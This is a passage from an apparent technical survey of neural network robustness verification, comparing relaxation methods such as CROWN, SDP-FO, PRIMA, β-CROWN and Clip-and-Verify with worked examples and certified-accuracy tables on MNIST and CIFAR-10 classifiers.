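m = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The two ReLU inputs are z₁ and z₂, and their outputs are h₁ and h₂. Each input ranges from −2 to 2, but they can't both be 2, because z₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and z₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1. h₁ + h₂ is at most 2, so the true minimum of m is 0.5.

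IBP allows both outputs to be 2 and returns −1.5. CROWN uses the upper line h ≤ (z + 2)/2 for each neuron, which gives m ≥ 0.5 − x₁ and a bound of −0.5. The LP also gives −0.5. α-CROWN can't improve on this, because it optimises the lower lines and this bound uses only upper ones. Optimising the hidden intervals doesn't help either, because they are already exact.

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives results for α-CROWN on its own, but limits the Euclidean length ρ of the whole change to the image (its ℓ₂ norm) instead of the change to each pixel. On a fully connected MNIST network at ρ = 1, α-CROWN certified 1.5% of 200 images in 1.2 seconds each. An LP with the tightest hidden-layer bounds that linear programming can give certified 9% in 75 seconds each. PGD left 54% of the images correctly classified, so most of the gap between α-CROWN's 1.5% and that 54% came from relaxing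 each neuron separately.

The networks in this experiment aren't strictly verification-agnostic, because Chiu and colleagues retrained them to limit how fast the outputs can change with the input. Without this retraining, few images would have been robust at these radii.

### Constraints on several neurons

A multi-neuron relaxation adds constraints that link the outputs of several ReLUs. In the example, one valid constraint is

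h₁ + h₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1.

The left side minus the right side is convex in the inputs, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the input box. Checking the four corners gives a maximum of 0. CROWN's two upper lines add up to the same expression with 2 in place of 1. With the new constraint, m ≥ 1.5 − x₁, so the bound is 0.5, which is exact.

Joint constraints on groups of neurons can overcome the convex relaxation barrier, but useful groups are hard to find. A network with 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs, so a verifier can constrain only some of them.

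*Beta-CROWN* (2021) compares several multi-neuron verifiers and identifies PRIMA as generally the strongest. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with about 20,000 neurons, PRIMA certified 38.0% of 200 images at ε = 2/255, while CROWN certified 21.5%. PRIMA took an average of 344 seconds per image and CROWN took half a second.

### Semidefinite relaxation

Semidefinite programming (SDP) starts from a description of the ReLU that is exact but includes a product of variables:

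h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h(h − z) = 0.

The relaxation replaces every product of two variables with a new variable and arranges the new variables in a matrix P. If v is the vector containing 1, the inputs and all the hidden outputs, P should equal vvᵀ. Enforcing this equality would make the problem as hard as before, so the SDP requires only that P be positive semidefinite (wᵀPw ≥ 0 for every vector w), a condition that links every pair of neurons.

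In the example, let a = 2h − z for each neuron, which for a real ReLU equals |z|. The product constraint gives a² = z², so

a₁² + a₂² = z₁² + z₂² = 2x₁² + 2x₂² ≤ 4.

Two numbers whose squares add up to at most 4 have a sum of at most 2√2. Since h₁ + h₂ = x₁ + (a₁ + a₂)/2, the outputs add up to at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. These steps all remain valid in the relaxation, so the SDP proves m ≥ 0.09, which verifies the input even though the bound isn't exact.

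Standard SDP solvers need memory proportional to the fourth power of the number of neurons. Dathathri and colleagues estimate about 10 petabytes for a network with 10,000 neurons. Their method, SDP-FO, needs memory proportional only to the number of neurons. It works on the dual problem, where any permitted values of the dual variables give a valid bound, so it can stop before reaching the optimum. Each step needs an eigenvector of a very large matrix. SDP-FO approximates this eigenvector through forward and backward passes, without storing the matrix. At the end, it computes an eigenvalue exactly to make the final bound sound.

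The next table gives the percentage of 500 MNIST images that each method certified on three fully connected networks with about 1,000 neurons. SDP-FO took at most about 15 minutes for each competing class on a graphics processor.

| Training | ε | Ordinary accuracy | LP | SDP-FO | PGD limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For LP verification | 0.1 | 92.8 | 79.4 | 80.2 | 81.2 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 98.4 | 26.6 | 91.0 | 93.4 |
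| Natural | 0.05 | 98.0 | 1.8 | 28.0 | 46.6 |

SDP-FO gains less than one percentage point over the LP on the network with certified training, but more than 64 on the adversarially trained one. The naturally trained network is harder to verify, even at half the radius. SDP-FO leaves 18.6% of the images undecided on that network, and a mixed-integer solver certified only 6.0% in earlier work.

The SDP's tightness comes from the relaxation itself, not only from better hidden bounds. In the ℓ₂ experiment of Chiu and colleagues, an LP and a full SDP used the same hidden bounds. The LP certified 9% of the images, while the SDP certified 53%, one point below the PGD limit, but took about 0.3 hours per image.

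### Branch and bound

For a ReLU network, a branch-and-bound verifier usually splits the problem at an unstable neuron into the cases z ≥ 0 and z < 0. In either case the ReLU is linear, so the neuron no longer needs a relaxation.

In the example, if z₁ < 0 then h₁ = 0, and CROWN's upper line for the other neuron gives m ≥ 0.5. If z₁ ≥ 0, CROWN still gives only m ≥ −0.5, so the verifier also splits z₂. When z₂ ≥ 0, m equals 2.5 − 2x₁, and when z₂ < 0, it equals 2.5 − x₁ − x₂. The minimum over the input box is 0.5 in both cases, which completes the proof.

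Plain CROWN can replace the ReLU with a straight line in each case, but it still minimises over the whole input box, including inputs on the wrong side of the split. β-CROWN corrects for this by subtracting βz from the lower bound in a case with z ≥ 0, where β ≥ 0. For inputs that belong to the case, βz is never negative, so the bound remains valid. Where z is negative, subtracting βz raises the bound, which can raise the minimum. The verifier chooses β by gradient steps, as it does the slopes in α-CROWN.

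Branch and bound may have to check up to 2ᵏ cases when a network has k unstable neurons. A naturally trained network may have thousands of unstable neurons at a large radius, so the method can succeed only if most branches end after relatively few splits.

Later methods make each case easier. GCP-CROWN adds cutting planes, which are linear constraints that can link several neurons, to β-CROWN's bounds. BICCOS derives more of these constraints from conflicts between splits that it finds during the search. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses the splits to discard parts of the input box. Suppose a case assumes z < 0 for some neuron, and CROWN has shown that z ≥ x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.8. Any input in this case must satisfy

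x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.8 ≤ 0.

If both inputs start between −1 and 1, this constraint forces x₁ ≤ −0.3 and x₂ ≤ 0.4. The remaining box has about a quarter of the original area, and the verifier can recompute hidden bounds over it with little computation. It can also apply the constraint directly to the bounds of selected hidden neurons.

### The same networks under each method

The networks that Dathathri and colleagues introduced have become a common test set, so results from 2020 to 2025 can be compared. CNN-A has about 10,000 neurons and 200,000 weights, and CNN-B has about 20,000 neurons and 2 million weights. The table gives the percentage of images certified. The last method column shows results for *Clip-and-Verify* combined with BICCOS.

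| Network and training | ε | CROWN | SDP-FO | PRIMA | β-CROWN (2021) | Clip-and-Verify | PGD limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A, adversarial | 0.3 | 1.0 | 43.4 | 44.5 | 70.5 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A, adversarial | 2/255 | 35.5 | 39.6 | 41.5 | 44.0 | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A, mixed | 2/255 | 23.5 | 39.6 | 37.5 | 41.5 | 48.0 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B, adversarial | 2/255 | 21.5 | 32.8 | 38.0 | 46.5 | 51.5 | 65.0 |
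| Average time per image | | 0.1–0.6 s | Over 20 h | 5–344 s | 6–50 s | 3–8 s | |

("Mixed" training combines natural and adversarial training. The times come from different hardware, and those for *Clip-and-Verify* cover only the images it verified, so they leave out runs that reached the time limit.)

On the MNIST network, CROWN certified 2 of the 200 images and *Clip-and-Verify* certified 152, one below the limit. CROWN's low score therefore came almost entirely from loose bounds. On CNN-B, 13.5% of the images are still undecided, so the larger network is still hard to verify even at a small radius. Dathathri and colleagues likewise found that SDP-FO fell further below the PGD limit as networks grew.

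Most of the improvement since β-CROWN comes from cutting planes. BICCOS alone certified 76.0%, 48.5%, 48.0% and 51.0% of the images on these four networks. Clipping added half a percentage point on CNN-B and nothing on the others, but it reduced the average time on all four.

The figures in the SDP-FO column are slightly harder to compare because they appear to come from 500 images instead of 200. The LP baseline in the original SDP-FO comparison is a bigger problem. On CNN-B, Dathathri and colleagues report that the LP certified 2.2%, but CROWN certified 21.5% in the later experiment. The LP can't be looser than CROWN when both use the same hidden intervals, and the difference is too large for the choice of images to explain. The LP probably started from much looser hidden intervals, so the jump from 2.2% with the LP to 32.8% with SDP-FO exaggerates what semidefinite constraints add on this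 network.

### Larger networks in recent results

CNN-B is the largest network in these comparisons that clearly had no certified training. *Clip-and-Verify* also covers larger inputs and other architectures, but those results are weaker evidence about verification-agnostic networks. It verified 65.5% of the instances in VNN-COMP's CIFAR-100 benchmark, where attacks set an upper bound of 84.0%, but those networks had certified training. It also verified 61% of the instances for a vision transformer with about 76,000 weights, but the benchmark's designers had already filtered the images, so this figure doesn't estimate the network's certified accuracy.

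Chiu and colleagues verified a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million weights against ℓ₂ perturbations of size 8/255. The results for 200 images were:

| Method | Certified | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 2.5% | 47 s |
| β-CROWN | 5.0% | 289 s |
| BICCOS | 6.0% | 282 s |
| Product of layer-wise limits | 47.5% | 1.2 s in total |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% | 73 s |
| PGD limit | 72.5% | |

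The method in the fourth row finds the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change in its input, then multiplies these factors. It does well here because Chiu and colleagues trained the network to keep that product small. On a network without such training, the method could be far too loose.

CROWN's bounds on hidden layers replace the ℓ₂ ball with the box around it. In n dimensions, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. SDP-CROWN uses a semidefinite argument to adjust the constant in CROWN's linear bounds to fit the ball, and adds only one parameter per layer. For a single ReLU layer centred at zero, the adjustment changes an error term from ρ‖g‖₁ to ρ‖g‖₂, where g contains the negative coefficients of the linear bound. This can shrink the term by a factor of up to √n. The improvement is specific to ℓ₂ perturbations, so it wouldn't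 apply to the per-pixel radii in the other tables.

None of these methods can verify networks nearly as large as full-size image classifiers. *Beta-CROWN* describes all branch-and-bound verifiers as limited to relatively small models, far from ImageNet scale.

### Changing the radius, the network or the guarantee

A smaller radius helps with both causes of failure because it leaves fewer adversarial examples and fewer unstable neurons. Reducing the radius from 0.2 to 0.1 lowered the PGD error of Gowal and colleagues' naturally trained MNIST network from 99.57% to 27.72%. However, the guarantee then covers fewer perturbations, so a smaller radius makes sense only if it still covers the changes that matter in use.

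A looser verifier may succeed only at a much smaller radius. Dathathri and colleagues tested this on an image generator with about 10,000 neurons. They tried to prove that small changes to its input code keep the output close to the original image. IBP succeeded on half the test samples at a radius of about 0.01 standard deviations of the code, and SDP-FO did so at about 0.5.

**Retraining for verifiability** can cost little accuracy or a great deal. Gowal and colleagues report these error rates on unperturbed images:

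| Dataset | Test ε | Natural | Adversarial | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.65% | 0.59% | 1.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 16.66% | 15.54% | 29.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 16.66% | 20.33% | 50.51% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | 48.84% | 51.52% | 84.04% |

On ImageNet, IBP training reduced ordinary accuracy from 51.16% to 15.96% and made it possible to certify 6.13% of the images. The adversarially trained network withstood PGD on 29.97%, but Gowal and colleagues could not prove it robust on any of those images. *Veriphi* (2026) still calls certified training on complex datasets challenging, whereas adversarial training scales well to them.

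Retraining a network for verification doesn't always yield more certificates than using a better verifier. In the SDP-FO results for small MNIST networks, the adversarially trained network had higher ordinary and certified accuracy than the network trained for LP verification. Using a better verifier instead of retraining is an option only when the network is small enough for a computationally intensive one.

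Fine-tuning the existing weights with a certified loss would avoid training from scratch. But it would still have to remove cancelling paths or make neurons stable, so there is no reason to expect the drop in accuracy to disappear.

**Randomised smoothing** replaces the network with a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the most common prediction. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate and the top class has probability at least p > 1/2, the prediction can't change within an ℓ₂ radius of

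R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.32. The calculation doesn't use the network's weights, so it applies to networks of any size.

The bound on p comes from random samples, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and each prediction needs many forward passes. The ℓ₂ radius can also correspond to a small per-pixel radius. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so an ℓ₂ ball of radius 0.32 contains a box with a radius of only about 1.5/255. Dathathri and colleagues don't count smoothing as verification-agnostic, because it changes the predictor and usually requires training with noise.

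### Choosing a verifier when the training is fixed

The first step is to run a strong attack at the required radius. Images that the network misclassifies or the attack succeeds on need no further work, so *Beta-CROWN* leaves them out of its verification runs. If few images remain, a tighter verifier can't help much.

A sensible next step is to run both IBP and CROWN on the images that survived the attack, keeping the tighter bound for each hidden neuron and margin. CROWN took less than a second per image on CNN-B. If the two methods together certify nearly all of these images, slower verifiers are unnecessary.

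For ReLU networks with up to about 20,000 neurons and a per-pixel radius, the evidence favours α-CROWN followed by branch and bound with cutting planes. Images whose margin bounds are only slightly below zero are usually the best to try first. If a bound is in the negative thousands, the search would probably need too many splits to finish.

For small fully connected networks, it can be worth spending more time on the hidden-layer bounds. On an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, *Beta-CROWN* used 80% of the time budget to compute some of these bounds with a mixed-integer solver before branching. It certified 69.9% of 1,000 images, compared with 51.0% for PRIMA and 16.0% for CROWN. A full SDP is also practical at about this size, and it suits properties that involve squares, such as the image generator's reconstruction error. For ℓ₂ perturbations, SDP-CROWN is a better starting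 point than α-CROWN.

Trying more than one tool takes little extra work because VNN-COMP has standardised the file formats for networks and properties, as Kaulen and colleagues describe in their report on the 2025 competition. Published scores are a weaker guide for networks that were not trained to be verified, because many benchmark networks had some certified training.

If many images are still undecided at the time limit, the verifier can search for the largest radius it can certify for each one. Results at the original radius should still report the percentages of certified, successfully attacked and undecided images separately.
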